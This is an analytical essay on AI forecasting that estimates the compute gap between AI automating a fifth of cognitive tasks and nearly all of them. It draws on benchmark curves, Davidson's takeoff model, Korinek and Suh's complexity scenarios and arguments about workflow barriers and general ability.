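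Even benchmarks of equal difficulty can differ greatly in how much a model must improve to go from a low score to a high one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, with WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A model with a capability score of 145.4 should get half of either benchmark right, but going from 20 to 80 percent takes about 13 capability points on ARC-AGI and 35 on WeirdML.

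The table also includes two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school word problems) and OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems), using scores that Epoch AI published alongside an earlier version of the index. For these two, the climb is the distance between actual models that scored close to 20 and 90 percent.

| Benchmark | Index points from about 20 to 90 percent | OOMs | OOMs from 20 to 99 percent, on a logistic curve |
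|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI | 17 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 17 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| GSM8K | 25 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| WeirdML | 45 | 4.5 | 7.5 |

Going from 10 to 90 percent on these benchmarks takes about 2 to 5.5 OOMs, so the four OOMs assumed earlier are realistic, and the estimate of one OOM in *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* looks too low. Davidson's reading of the older research also suggests a large gap, since he found that two OOMs of compute typically raised scores on large collections such as BIG-Bench and MMLU by 10 to 40 percent. Even at the top of that range, a rise from 30 to 70 percent over two OOMs implies that going from 10 to 90 percent takes more than five.

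Differences in steepness affect how quickly benchmark scores rise as models improve. According to the fitted curves, ARC-AGI scores should have risen from 3 percent with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 97 percent with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, while WeirdML scores for the same two models should have risen only from 21 to 80 percent.

### The spread between easy and hard mathematics

The same data allow an estimate of the spread that does not depend on extrapolation. Three models each got about a quarter of the answers right on a different mathematics benchmark:

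| Benchmark | Model | Score | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | Falcon-40B, March 2023 | 25 percent | 104 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 23 percent | 132 |
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 (up to research level) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 25 percent | 150 |

The first and last rows are 46 points apart, or 4.6 OOMs. The spread within mathematics alone is therefore almost as wide as the five OOMs Davidson estimated for all cognitive work. The 4.6 OOM figure could easily be off by an OOM, since Baichuan 2-7B also scored 25 percent on GSM8K with only 94 index points.

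Whether the hardest mathematics belongs in the gap depends on the cut-off. Research mathematicians earn a tiny share of all pay, so a cut-off of 99 percent could exclude their most difficult work. But many better-paid kinds of work might be even harder for AI, and a comparison within mathematics provides no information about them.

A more general objection is that index points may not measure equal amounts of anything. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. This is a serious problem for measuring how much better GPT-5 is than GPT-4, but it matters less for the spread, which is a ratio of two amounts of compute. If we knew how much compute it took to reach 25 percent on each benchmark, we could calculate the spread without any scale of capability. We use the index only because those compute figures are missing,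 and the estimate fails if an OOM of compute adds many more points at one end of the scale than at the other.

### The same compute buys more in some subjects

There is evidence that the value of compute varies by subject. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) collects results from about 7,000 versions of language models on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, it estimates the score that only the best 2 percent of models exceeded. This shows what developers could achieve with that much compute if they did the rest of the training well.

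The results followed S-shaped curves. With 10²⁴ FLOP, the achievable score was 83 percent on a test of following instructions, 54 percent on difficult mathematics problems and 42 percent on graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to older models and tested them on newer ones to see whether they held over time. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models above the curve was within two percentage points of what the researchers expected. In mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the curve, so the same pre-training compute produced better results over time.

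Effective compute uses a single multiplier to account for better algorithms, but algorithms can improve some tasks more than others. Suppose new methods cut the compute needed to learn mathematics by a factor of 100, and the compute needed to learn factual knowledge by only a factor of 2. No single multiplier describes both changes, and the compute gap between a mathematics benchmark and a knowledge benchmark changes by 1.7 orders of magnitude. The order in which AI masters tasks then depends partly on what developers choose to work on.

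Scores on OTIS Mock AIME probably rose faster than growth in effective compute alone can explain. The best score rose from 10 percent in July 2024 to 91 percent in August 2025. The models with those scores are 22 index points apart, or about 2.2 OOMs, but effective compute should have grown by only about 1.1 OOMs in that time. Methods that teach models to reason at length probably account for much of the difference. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 22 percent without extended reasoning and 58 percent with it, although the training was the same.

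### How the choice of benchmarks affects the spread

Designers want a benchmark to distinguish between current models, so they avoid questions that all or none of them can answer. This makes the benchmarks of any one period similar in difficulty. Finnveden noticed that GPT-3 and its smaller versions improved at much the same rate in most categories, and he attributed this partly to this selection.

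The choice of questions also affects how steeply scores rise on a single benchmark. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a LessWrong post, explains that a test made of similar questions is very sensitive over a narrow range of capability. A wide mix of easy and hard questions covers more of the range but leaves few questions at each level, so the results are noisier. The steep rise on ARC-AGI may therefore reflect how similar its puzzles are.

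Comparing benchmarks from different years undoes some of the narrowing, because designers write harder benchmarks as models master the old ones. This is why the three mathematics benchmarks have such a wide spread. But designers can keep writing harder questions indefinitely, even if nobody would pay for the answers, so the spread across benchmark generations can also exceed the spread of paid work.

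Keeping only the questions that a model fails can also exaggerate difficulty. Finnveden warned that continued filtering could leave narrow tasks that are especially hard for AI but would rarely come up in practice. AI might be able to do every job and still fail such a test. Ho and colleagues say their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models score close to zero on them, where the curve is almost flat.

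Faulty questions are another source of error. According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the first version of FrontierMath had an error rate of 43 percent in the tiers used above, so a perfect model would have scored about 57 percent. GPT-5's score of 25 percent was 44 percent of that maximum. Measured against that maximum, models reached 25 percent at roughly 145 index points instead of 150, which reduces the spread in mathematics from 4.6 to about 4.1 OOMs.

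Epoch AI now corrects for known errors, but even a few unknown ones make it impossible to observe the top of the curve. If 2 percent of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 98 percent, and a model that still makes real mistakes might score the same. Such a benchmark cannot show whether AI's true accuracy has risen from 98 to 99.9 percent, which takes 2.7 OOMs on the example curve with a four-OOM climb.

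Developers might also make a benchmark look easy by training for it. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing benchmarks that leading AI companies report with ones they don't. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, or about 0.3 OOMs, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Training for the test therefore seems unlikely to explain much of a spread of several OOMs.

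The tasks that benchmarks omit are a bigger concern. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favours mathematics and reasoning, often lacks realism and covers only a small part of economically useful work. The research organisation METR's suite of longer tasks fills some of the gaps, as do tests built from paid work. But work that is hard to turn into a test, such as running a project for months or diagnosing a fault in someone's house, may also be hard to train AI to do, because training also requires some way to judge success. If so, the missing tasks are mostly difficult ones, and Davidson's estimate of three OOMs, which he inferred from Finnveden's benchmarks, is more likely to be too low than too high.

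## Whether a long tail of hard tasks widens the gap

Benchmarks leave out much of the work that may be hardest for AI, and the upper end of the gap depends on that work. Suppose AI could go from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 95 percent with two more orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, but needed another six for the last 5 percent. The gap would then be eight OOMs, six of them due to a small group of unusually demanding tasks, which forecasters call a long tail.

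### Why some tasks are easier for AI

Davidson expects AI's uneven abilities to make the gap wide, and the *Takeoff speeds report* lists nine possible causes of the unevenness. The most obvious is that some tasks have far more training data than others. Programmers have put an enormous amount of their work online, whereas hardly anyone records how a manager settles a dispute or a plumber traces a leak. Another cause is that some tasks are more similar to pre-training than others. Learning to predict text gives a model most of the skills it needs to draft a letter, but few of those it needs to thread a needle.

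Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A computer can test a program in seconds, so a model can attempt thousands of programming problems and learn from each result without a person checking its work. Nobody can check a ten-year business plan that quickly. Developers can speed up practice of physical skills with simulations. But real objects slip, bend and reflect light in ways that simulations get slightly wrong, so a skill that works in simulation may fail with real objects.

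Other causes have less to do with learning. Computers can store huge amounts of information, and they don't sleep or get bored, which helps with work that needs constant attention. Some tasks tolerate errors better than others, and some give useful feedback within seconds instead of months.

Developers have built specialised systems for some tasks and neglected others, but this cause on the list may be temporary. A task that is hard only because few people have tried to automate it should become easier once it is among the few still worth automating. Part of today's tail may therefore shrink without much more compute.

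Erdil looks to evolution for a deeper explanation. He expects a task to be hard for AI if natural selection has had a long time to refine how the brain does it, and if doing it better helped animals survive and reproduce. Time matters because selection is slow. Even in laboratory bacteria, where resistance to an antibiotic is a huge advantage, resistant strains can take hundreds of generations to predominate. Sight and muscle control are old and valuable. Communication is old too, but before human culture took off, an animal gained little from being good at it when the rest of its species was not.

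When evolution has refined a skill heavily, nearly everyone has it to a similar degree, so a large difference between average and outstanding people with the same training is a rough sign that AI will master the skill early. On this basis, Erdil expected in December 2024 that AI would take over software engineering, the reasoning parts of science, and the writing of novels and music before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Mathematics and programming have since been among the areas of fastest progress.

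However, his account predicts the order in which tasks will be automated, not how much more compute the later ones will need. It is consistent with a surgeon's work taking one OOM more than a programmer's, or six. The tail also depends on Davidson's definition of a cognitive task, which includes the brain's control of a surgeon's hands. If the gap covered only work that people can do remotely, it would exclude many of the tasks that Erdil considers hardest.

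### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson quantifies one source of unevenness by comparing two AI systems of about the same size. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for playing StarCraft, had 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, had 117 million parameters and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. AlphaStar took 20,000 times as much compute, or 4.3 OOMs more.

GPT-1 learned by predicting text, which gave it immediate feedback on its guess at every word. AlphaStar learned mainly by reinforcement. A game of StarCraft contains thousands of actions and ends in a single win or loss, so it is hard to tell from the result which actions helped. AlphaStar also trained in a league, where many versions of the program played one another, and each version used compute. Davidson attributes the difference to the league, to the noisier data and partly to the training horizon,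 which is how long a model must act before it is possible to tell whether a change helped.

He suspects that reinforcement learning generally takes several OOMs more compute than training a language model of similar size. If some jobs need systems like AlphaStar and others need only a language model, the gap should exceed four OOMs. The extra compute might add to the spread he inferred from benchmarks, which is partly why he considers eight OOMs plausible.

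But comparing AlphaStar with GPT-1 holds model size constant and lets skill vary. AlphaStar could beat almost any human player, while GPT-1 could barely keep a paragraph coherent. GPT-4, which writes better than many people, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 100 times as much as AlphaStar. So language takes more compute when the systems are matched by skill instead of size. This comparison is also imperfect, because GPT-4 can do far more than write, but it shows that the four-OOM gap between AlphaStar and GPT-1 doesn't measure the difference in compute between an easy task and a hard one.

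Training methods have also changed in a way that weakens the argument. Developers now usually pre-train a model on text and then improve it with reinforcement learning. The pre-trained model can already solve some of the practice problems, so it gets useful feedback from the start, whereas a system that began with random actions might need an enormous number of attempts before its first success. AlphaStar had a limited form of this advantage because it first learned to imitate recorded human games, but this helped it only with StarCraft. Pre-training on text helps with thousands of tasks, and developers only have to do it once.

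The extra compute needed for reinforcement learning has therefore probably fallen most for work that resembles text and has answers a computer can check. It may still be several OOMs for tasks such as controlling a robot in an unfamiliar house, where text helps less and practice is slow. Fewer tasks would then need large amounts of extra compute than Davidson had in mind, but those that do could need as much as he thought.

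### Reliability and driverless cars

Driving is the standard example of a task that AI could do fairly well long before it could do it well enough for public use. In 2007, six driverless cars completed a 60-mile course among other traffic in a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The public could not hail a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020, when Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened its service in Phoenix, Arizona.

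If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, it grew by two OOMs over those 13 years, before counting higher spending or better algorithms. By mid-2025, Waymo's cars had driven over 100 million miles without a driver, but only in certain cities.

The standard that they have to meet is very high. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, or one for every 80 million miles or so. This makes it hard even to find out whether a car is good enough. If a fleet has had no deaths, the distance it must cover to show with 95 percent confidence that it is no deadlier than the average driver is roughly:

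miles needed = 3 ÷ deaths per mile ≈ 250 million

Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. But if a company substantially changes its software, some of the earlier evidence may no longer apply.

Not all of this delay should be converted into compute. Waymo's service relies on detailed maps, several kinds of sensor and staff who can advise a car remotely, which all reduce what the driving software has to do alone. Testing and regulatory approval also take years but don't require a larger training run.

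On the other hand, such engineering takes far longer than the one year Davidson allows for AI to "readily perform" a task. An AI that could drive anywhere after a few months of adjustment would need to be much more capable than one with a decade of special preparation. The definition therefore raises the compute requirement for high-stakes tasks, because a developer can't rely on years of work around the model to compensate for its errors.

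### The curve in Davidson's model

The size of the gap doesn't say how tasks are spread between its two ends. To simulate takeoff, Davidson also needs an automation curve, which gives the compute required for every share of tasks from 0 to 100 percent. His model derives the whole curve from the AGI training requirement and the gap:

OOMs below AGI = k × gap ÷ 7

Here k is 0 for 100 percent of tasks, 4 for 50 percent, 7 for 20 percent, 8.5 for 10 percent, 9.5 for 5 percent and 10.5 for the point where automation begins. The model joins these points with straight lines on a logarithmic scale of compute. If AGI requires 10^36 2020-FLOP and the gap is four OOMs, AI can do 50 percent of tasks at about 10^33.7 2020-FLOP, 20 percent at 10^32 and 5 percent at about 10^30.6.

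This curve has no long tail, because progress is fastest at the end. Each OOM of effective FLOP automates about 9 percentage points of cognitive tasks between 5 and 10 percent automation, but about 22 points between 50 and 100 percent. The second half of cognitive work therefore takes only 2.3 OOMs.

Davidson made the curve steepen because recent increases in compute had unlocked very few tasks. Judging by its revenue, AI could still do less than 1 percent of all tasks. He expected a gradual transition in which each OOM unlocked more tasks than the last. This is a good reason to expect the curve to steepen at first, but it isn't evidence about the end, because an S-shaped curve would also start that way and then flatten once only the hardest tasks remained.

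Davidson also made the distance from about 1 to 20 percent half as long as the distance from 20 to 100 percent, although his best guess was that the first was at least as long as the second. He wanted to keep the model consistent with the AI of the time. If AGI took only 10³⁰ 2020-FLOP and the gap was four OOMs, equal distances would put 1 percent automation at 10²². Developers had already trained models with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so AI should have been well past 1 percent, but its revenue suggested it was not. Davidson takes this as a reason to think the true gap is smaller than the largest one his model can represent.

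He suspected that the distribution's exact shape mattered much less than the size of the gap, but he suggested testing other shapes, such as a log-normal, in which most tasks would need a middling number of OOMs and a few would need far fewer or far more. His draft lists an unwritten appendix on the shape of the distribution, with the note "maybe there's a tail of tasks?"

A simpler curve appears in *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy. It borrows Davidson's gap but makes automation a straight line in OOMs:

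share automated = starting share + (1 − starting share) × (OOMs above the threshold ÷ gap)

With a starting share near zero and a gap of four OOMs, each OOM automates 25 percent of tasks. This straight line is a deliberate simplification, and users can replace it with any other curve. *GATE* measures its gap from the point where automation starts to rise, but allows that this point could represent 10 or 20 percent automation. If the line starts near zero, AI reaches 20 percent after 0.8 OOMs, so a four-OOM gap in *GATE* is 3.2 OOMs by Davidson's definition.

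### How harder last tasks make the first ones easier

Because Davidson's curve depends on only two numbers, changing one end moves the other. A critic who examined the model's code showed that this can produce odd results. Suppose we learn that the hardest tasks need very large amounts of reinforcement learning, and we raise the AGI training requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹. We have learned nothing about easy tasks, so we keep 20 percent automation at 10³², which makes the gap seven OOMs.

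In the model, the requirement for 5 percent automation then falls from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5 effective FLOP. Assuming that hard tasks such as surgery are harder to automate therefore cuts the compute needed for easy tasks such as drafting emails by a factor of about 12. The model also assumes that investors start spending much more on AI once it can automate 6 percent of tasks, so under the new assumptions that surge comes about two and a half years earlier.

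The critic proposed a curve that avoids this. It fixes the compute for 10 and 5 percent automation at about 0.14 and 0.037 times the compute for 20 percent. The compute for 50 percent is a weighted average of the compute for 20 and 100 percent, with a weight of 0.005 on the 100 percent figure. With these numbers, the curve matches Davidson's original almost exactly when AGI takes 10³⁶ 2020-FLOP and the gap is four OOMs. The table gives the compute for each share of tasks as a power of ten, so 32 means 10³² 2020-FLOP.

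| Share of tasks | Davidson's curve, AGI at 36 | Davidson's curve, AGI at 39 | Critic's curve, AGI at 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 30.6 | 29.5 | 30.6 |
| 10 percent | 31.1 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| 20 percent | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 50 percent | 33.7 | 35 | 36.7 |
| 100 percent | 36 | 39 | 39 |

With the new curve, the early tasks stay where they were. In the simulation, takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

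But the critic's curve doesn't describe a long tail either. The average is in FLOP, not OOMs, so even a weight of 0.005 on a number as large as 10³⁹ dominates the result, and the 50 percent point rises by the same three OOMs as the AGI requirement. Nearly all the added difficulty falls between 20 and 50 percent, while the second half of the work still takes 2.3 OOMs. To represent a belief that only the last tasks are harder, the curve would also have to keep the 50 percent point fixed.

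There is also some reason to link the spread of tasks above 20 percent to the spread below it. The same causes of unevenness probably apply throughout, so if tasks are bunched closely together above 20 percent, they may well be bunched below it too. Davidson's formula makes this link rigid and the critic's removes it, but the true relationship is probably somewhere in between.

### Task difficulty with and without a limit

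Korinek and Suh (2024) model the tail more formally in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They divide human work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, preferably measured as the number of operations a machine needs to carry out the task. This can differ greatly from how hard the task feels to a person. An addition takes a computer one operation but may take a brain the equivalent of billions. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises exponentially. The pace of automation then depends on how tasks are distributed across levels of complexity.

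If complexity has no upper limit, some tasks always remain. Korinek and Suh represent this case with a Pareto distribution, in which each tenfold rise in the level removes the same fraction of the tasks that are left:

share not yet automated = (level of complexity)^(−λ)

A larger λ means a thinner tail. The "business-as-usual" scenario assumes that machines of all kinds already do 61 percent of tasks and that they take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year. At that rate, reaching 99 percent would take about 370 years.

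If complexity has a limit, automation finishes once machines reach it. In this case the formula is:

share not yet automated = (1 − x)^β

Here x is the fraction of the distance to the limit, in OOMs, that machines have covered. Korinek and Suh set β to 1, which gives the same straight line as *GATE*. They assume that full automation takes 20 years in one scenario and 5 in another, to match a range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023, and they choose the limit to fit. Korinek, summarising the work in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), calls the distribution of task complexity the key difference between the scenarios.

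If each additional OOM of training compute halves the share of tasks that AI still can't do, AI goes from doing 20 percent of tasks to 95 percent in four OOMs. The table compares this with a linear path that has the same endpoints.

| From 20 percent of tasks to | OOMs with a limit (straight line) | OOMs without a limit (Pareto) |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 99 percent | 4.2 | 6.3 |
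| 99.9 percent | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| 100 percent | 4.3 | No amount is enough |

Two forecasters could therefore agree on how much compute AI needs to automate 95 percent of cognitive tasks and still disagree by more than five orders of magnitude about how much it needs to automate 99.9 percent.

Korinek and Suh measure the compute needed to do a task, not to learn it, so their scenarios have to be converted before they apply to training compute. Under compute-optimal scaling, a model that takes ten times as much compute to run takes about 100 times as much to train. Davidson's central estimates follow the same pattern, with the range from 20 to 100 percent of tasks spanning two OOMs of running compute and four of training compute. The tail is therefore about twice as long, in OOMs, for training compute, but the conversion doesn't change whether the tail is finite.

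There is a good argument that the computation needed for the long tail of hard tasks has a limit. People do all of this work with brains of limited computing power, so no task that people can do needs unlimited computation. Korinek and Suh give this as their reason for considering a limit. They suggest that an endless tail might instead reflect choices, since societies may want priests, judges and lawmakers to be human even when machines could do the work. Such jobs don't widen the effective FLOP gap, because AI could still do them.

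Korinek and Suh argue that new jobs mostly recombine old tasks. Writing instructions for a language model, for example, was a new occupation, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the result and trying again. If Korinek and Suh are right, the supply of basic tasks is fixed, so new jobs can keep appearing without extending the tail indefinitely.

Because the brain is finite, the gap must be finite too, but this limit still allows a long tail of hard tasks and doesn't rule out a gap of eight OOMs. If β is 3 instead of 1, the last 5 percent of tasks accounts for more than a third of the total distance in OOMs.

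Korinek and Suh also simulate a mixed scenario, in which AI quickly automates a large share of work but an unbounded tail of hard tasks remains. AI could then pass 20 percent automation very quickly and never reach 100 percent. Wages collapse at first because too many people compete for the remaining work. They start rising again after about nine years, once the economy has built enough machines to make human labour scarce. This scenario may be the closest to what many people expect if AI masters office work well before manual skills.

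### Whether the last tasks matter

One reply is that the last tasks may become automatable at about the same time. If surgery, plumbing and car repair all depend on the same missing ability, such as fine control of a hand by sight, a single advance could make all three automatable, and the tail would look long until shortly before it disappeared. Davidson gives a related argument about jobs that share many of the same subtasks. The steep end of his automation curve fits this view, although he doesn't defend the curve that way. But if the remaining tasks are hard for unrelated reasons, such as scarce data for one and a need for extreme reliability for another, the tail would not disappear all at once.

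Another reply is that the last few percent of tasks are worth little. By Davidson's weights, the last 1 percent accounts for only 1 percent of 2020 pay, and a forecaster could reasonably leave it out of "practically all". But as machines make some tasks cheap, the tasks that still need people become more important, as has happened with health care and education. Davidson estimates that automating 90 percent of tasks would raise output per person at least tenfold, partly because everyone could move to the remaining 10 percent. The speed of those remaining tasks would then limit the speed of everything else.

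How much they hold back output depends on the number of machines. In Korinek and Suh's model, automating further tasks stops adding to output once the automated share reaches:

machine capacity ÷ (machine capacity + human labour)

If machines can do ten times as much work as people, this threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Beyond it, there are enough people to do everything machines can't, and the machines are fully occupied with what they can already do. Automating the last 9 percent would add no output until someone built more machines.

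With AI, machine capacity could be much larger than that. Davidson thinks the world could run 10 trillion copies of AGI when it first appears, or nearly 3,000 for each of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. If the AI available just before then were about as plentiful, human labour would limit output until AI could do all but about 0.03 percent of the work.

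## Whether general ability and workflow barriers narrow the gap

A long tail of hard tasks would widen the gap, but two other factors could narrow it. First, it is hard to hand over part of a job, so AI may be close to doing whole jobs before it can usefully take over even a fifth of the work. Second, if most tasks depend on the same general ability to learn and correct mistakes, AI with enough of that ability for some jobs will have nearly enough for the rest.

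### A model with 100 tasks

The *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates the practical difficulty with the example of giving a presentation. Someone has to research the subject, plan the talk, write it, check it for errors and deliver it. Suppose AI can write the talk, but only from a plan in a particular format. A person then has to produce that plan and check the result against the research. If this takes as long as writing the talk, the AI saves no time, even though it can do one of the steps.

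Davidson turns this into a toy model. All work consists of 100 small tasks, and each job needs 90 of them. AI masters the tasks one at a time, in random order. A firm can automate part of a job only once AI can do at least 80 of its 90 tasks, because handing over fewer is too difficult in practice. When AI has mastered n tasks, it can do 0.9 × n of the tasks in an average job, so firms can start automating that job when:

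0.9 × n = 80, or n ≈ 89

Some jobs reach this point slightly earlier than others, depending on which ten tasks they do without. For a large number of jobs, the probabilities work out as follows:

| Tasks AI has mastered | Jobs that firms can partly automate | Share of all work AI can take over | Jobs AI can do completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86 | 3 percent | 3 percent | 0 percent |
| 87 | 12 percent | 11 percent | 0 percent |
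| 88 | 34 percent | 31 percent | 0 percent |
| 89 | 71 percent | 63 percent | 0 percent |
| 90 | 100 percent | 90 percent | 0 percent |
| 99 | 100 percent | 99 percent | 10 percent |
| 100 | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

AI passes the 20 percent mark at the 88th of 100 tasks, when 12 remain. If firms could hand over tasks one by one, AI would pass it at the 20th, when 80 remain.

How much this narrows the gap depends on how much compute separates the last 12 tasks. If the last 80 tasks are evenly spaced over five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute, the last 12 take only 0.75 OOMs. But if there is a long tail, in which each OOM halves the number of tasks left, going from 80 remaining tasks to one takes 6.3 OOMs, and going from 12 to one still takes 3.6. If the hardest tasks are far apart in compute, the gap stays wide even with severe workflow barriers.

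Davidson stresses that jobs share most of their tasks, but the assumption that AI masters tasks in a random order matters more. If there were 1,000 tasks and each job needed 90, most jobs would have little in common, yet AI would still have to master about 86 percent of the tasks to pass the 20 percent mark. But AI tends to master related tasks together. It has improved much faster at programming than at plumbing, so it can do most of a programmer's tasks but few of a plumber's. AI could therefore become able to do a fifth of all work early, in a limited number of occupations, and workflow barriers would narrow the gap only slightly.

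The threshold of 80 is also only an illustration. If firms could begin once AI could do half of a job's tasks, AI would pass the 20 percent mark at around the 50th task, with half of the tasks left.

### Why the one-year limit matters

As evidence of workflow barriers, Davidson cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found in 2018 that machine learning could automate some tasks in most occupations but could fully automate few occupations. Alone, this finding suggests a wide gap, because AI could do part of nearly every job long before it could do all of any job. But Brynjolfsson also found that firms usually have to redesign jobs to benefit, and the practical argument for a narrower gap depends on this second finding.

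The argument becomes stronger because Davidson counts a task only if AI can "readily" perform it, meaning that firms could make the necessary changes within a year. According to his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, businesses typically take decades to restructure their work for partial automation. AI that could do a fifth of the work only after such a restructuring doesn't count, so reaching the 20 percent mark requires a more capable AI that needs less help. The requirement for full automation should rise less, because AI that can do a whole job could take it over much as a new employee would, using the existing procedures.

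The size of this effect depends on how fast AI improves. If crossing the gap took several decades, firms could reorganise along the way, and the remaining changes might fit within a year, which would widen the gap. Davidson's simulations suggested that developers would cross even a wide gap in under 20 years, so he expected firms to have little time to reorganise. This reasoning is partly circular, because a fast crossing leaves workflows as they are, which narrows the gap and makes the crossing faster still.

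Reorganisation can achieve a lot when there is time. Davidson suggests that people may have automated over 80 percent of the cognitive tasks done in 1700, when most workers farmed, using methods that are nowhere near able to automate all of them. This took about three centuries, so it is poor evidence of what firms could do in a year.

He gives the practical argument a weight of four out of five, the same as benchmarks, but concludes from it only that the gap should be smaller, not by how much. He also doesn't think the barriers could close the gap completely, because even if there were no time to restructure workflows, AI that can do part of a job should be somewhat easier to develop than AI that can do all of it.

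### AI tools that fit into existing work

Workflow barriers are lower when AI can use the same language, files and programs as people do. Someone using a chatbot can describe a task in ordinary words, paste in a document and correct the answer, without waiting for the firm to change its procedures. An AI that accepts rough notes for the presentation doesn't need a plan in a special format. In the toy model, tools like these would reduce the number of tasks AI must master before firms can use it.

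AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* makes a similar point about technology in general. Firms seldom have to replace a person all at once, because a new technology can usually complement people first, though less efficiently than a fully integrated system would. For example, drivers let a computer choose the route while they steer. But a computer that reacts quickly but can't drive safely is harder to use this way, because the driver can't make use of its speed.

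Similar limits apply in offices. A lawyer can ask AI to summarise a contract and then negotiate the terms herself. But if a task depends on months of dealings with a client, explaining them to the AI may take longer than doing the task. Checking the answer also takes time, especially when mistakes would be serious. These barriers go away only when AI can find the context and check its own work, and AI that can do both is probably close to doing the whole job.

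Better tools therefore weaken the practical argument most where tasks are self-contained, such as translating a document or writing a short program. If such tasks make up much of the first 20 percent of cognitive work, AI can automate that share without firms redesigning many jobs. The gap would then be much wider than in the toy model, where AI can't take on any job until it has mastered nearly everything.

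### A threshold of general ability

The argument from general ability also centres on the ability to find context and correct mistakes. People learn plumbing, accountancy and surgery with the same kind of brain, and AI may likewise reach a point where it can pick up unfamiliar work and notice its own errors. It would then need little extra training for most tasks. The gap would be narrow only if AI could do less than about a fifth of the work just before that point and nearly all of it soon after. It could still be wide if AI passes 20 percent by other means first, or if many tasks remain difficult afterwards.

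Error correction shows how such a threshold could arise. Suppose a piece of work contains ten mistakes, and each time AI fixes one it introduces r new ones on average. If r is below 1, the number of fixes it needs is:

fixes needed = 10 ÷ (1 − r)

AI finishes after 20 fixes when r is 0.5 and after 100 when r is 0.9. If r is 1 or more, mistakes appear at least as fast as AI removes them, so on average it makes no progress. A small reduction in r can therefore turn an AI that rarely finishes long projects into one that usually does.

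Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI that improves itself, using a nuclear reactor to illustrate how a smooth change in design can produce an abrupt change in output. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange about Paul Christiano's essay on takeoff speeds, he notes that a reactor behaves very differently if each generation of neutrons is 1.001 times the size of the last rather than 0.999 times.

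Yudkowsky's main evidence for a general ability is again human evolution, from which he infers that a modest addition to a mind can make many kinds of work possible at once. According to AI Impacts, some people also suspect that intelligence has a simple core and that today's deep learning methods may already contain it, needing only more hardware and adjustment.

But even if error correction has a threshold, AI doesn't have to cross it for all tasks at once, because mistakes are much easier to detect in some kinds of work than in others. So r could fall below 1 for programming several OOMs before it does for running a company. General ability narrows the gap only if the same improvement gets AI past the threshold in most kinds of work.

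### Christiano's objections

Christiano argues that if universality, the ability to learn any kind of work, is valuable, developers will give up speed or spend more to get it. It should therefore appear as early as possible, in AI that is still weak in other respects, and much of the improvement would come after AI becomes universal. He therefore objects to picturing early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually disappears, since on that picture AI would be of little use until it became universal and then suddenly be very useful.

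Yudkowsky finds it very plausible that general AI will start out weak, but replies that this doesn't show how long the rest will take. He argues that developers might give a promising general system 100 times more compute, and that nothing in Christiano's argument rules out a very large improvement as a result. For the FLOP gap, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how much capability those two OOMs would add.

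Christiano also objects to the idea that AI needs a "secret sauce", an ingredient without which it can't be universal at all. He thinks technologies rarely depend on one missing ingredient, and notes that AI applications so far have owed relatively little to single key insights. In 2018 he even thought that developers could already build a universal AI that would keep learning by itself, and that the only reason they didn't was that it would be extremely slow and no better at the tasks they cared about. If he was right, universality was already possible and developers just had to make it efficient, which they can do gradually.

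Yudkowsky counters with examples in which a few ideas made a large difference, such as fission weapons, DeepMind's AlphaGo and the transformer. AI Impacts' reply to this kind of argument is that society has invented many simple things, but very large jumps in progress have been rare. Someone who expects such a jump from AI therefore needs a reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple, or that simple inventions cause jumps more often than one would infer from the historical record.

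Language models have so far developed more as Christiano expected, becoming useful for many kinds of work while remaining worse than professionals at others. Yudkowsky had allowed for this possibility in 2021, when he described GPT-3's generality as "weirdly shallow" and said such systems might have large effects before any with deeper understanding arrived. If shallow systems can automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and deeper understanding takes far more compute, the gap is wide even though a threshold exists.

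### Whether AI's abilities rise together

If most tasks draw on one general ability, a model that does well on one test should also do well on others. Charles Spearman found this pattern in people in 1904. Researchers study it with factor analysis, which uses a few hidden quantities, called factors, to explain the correlations among many test scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that one general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in people's scores.

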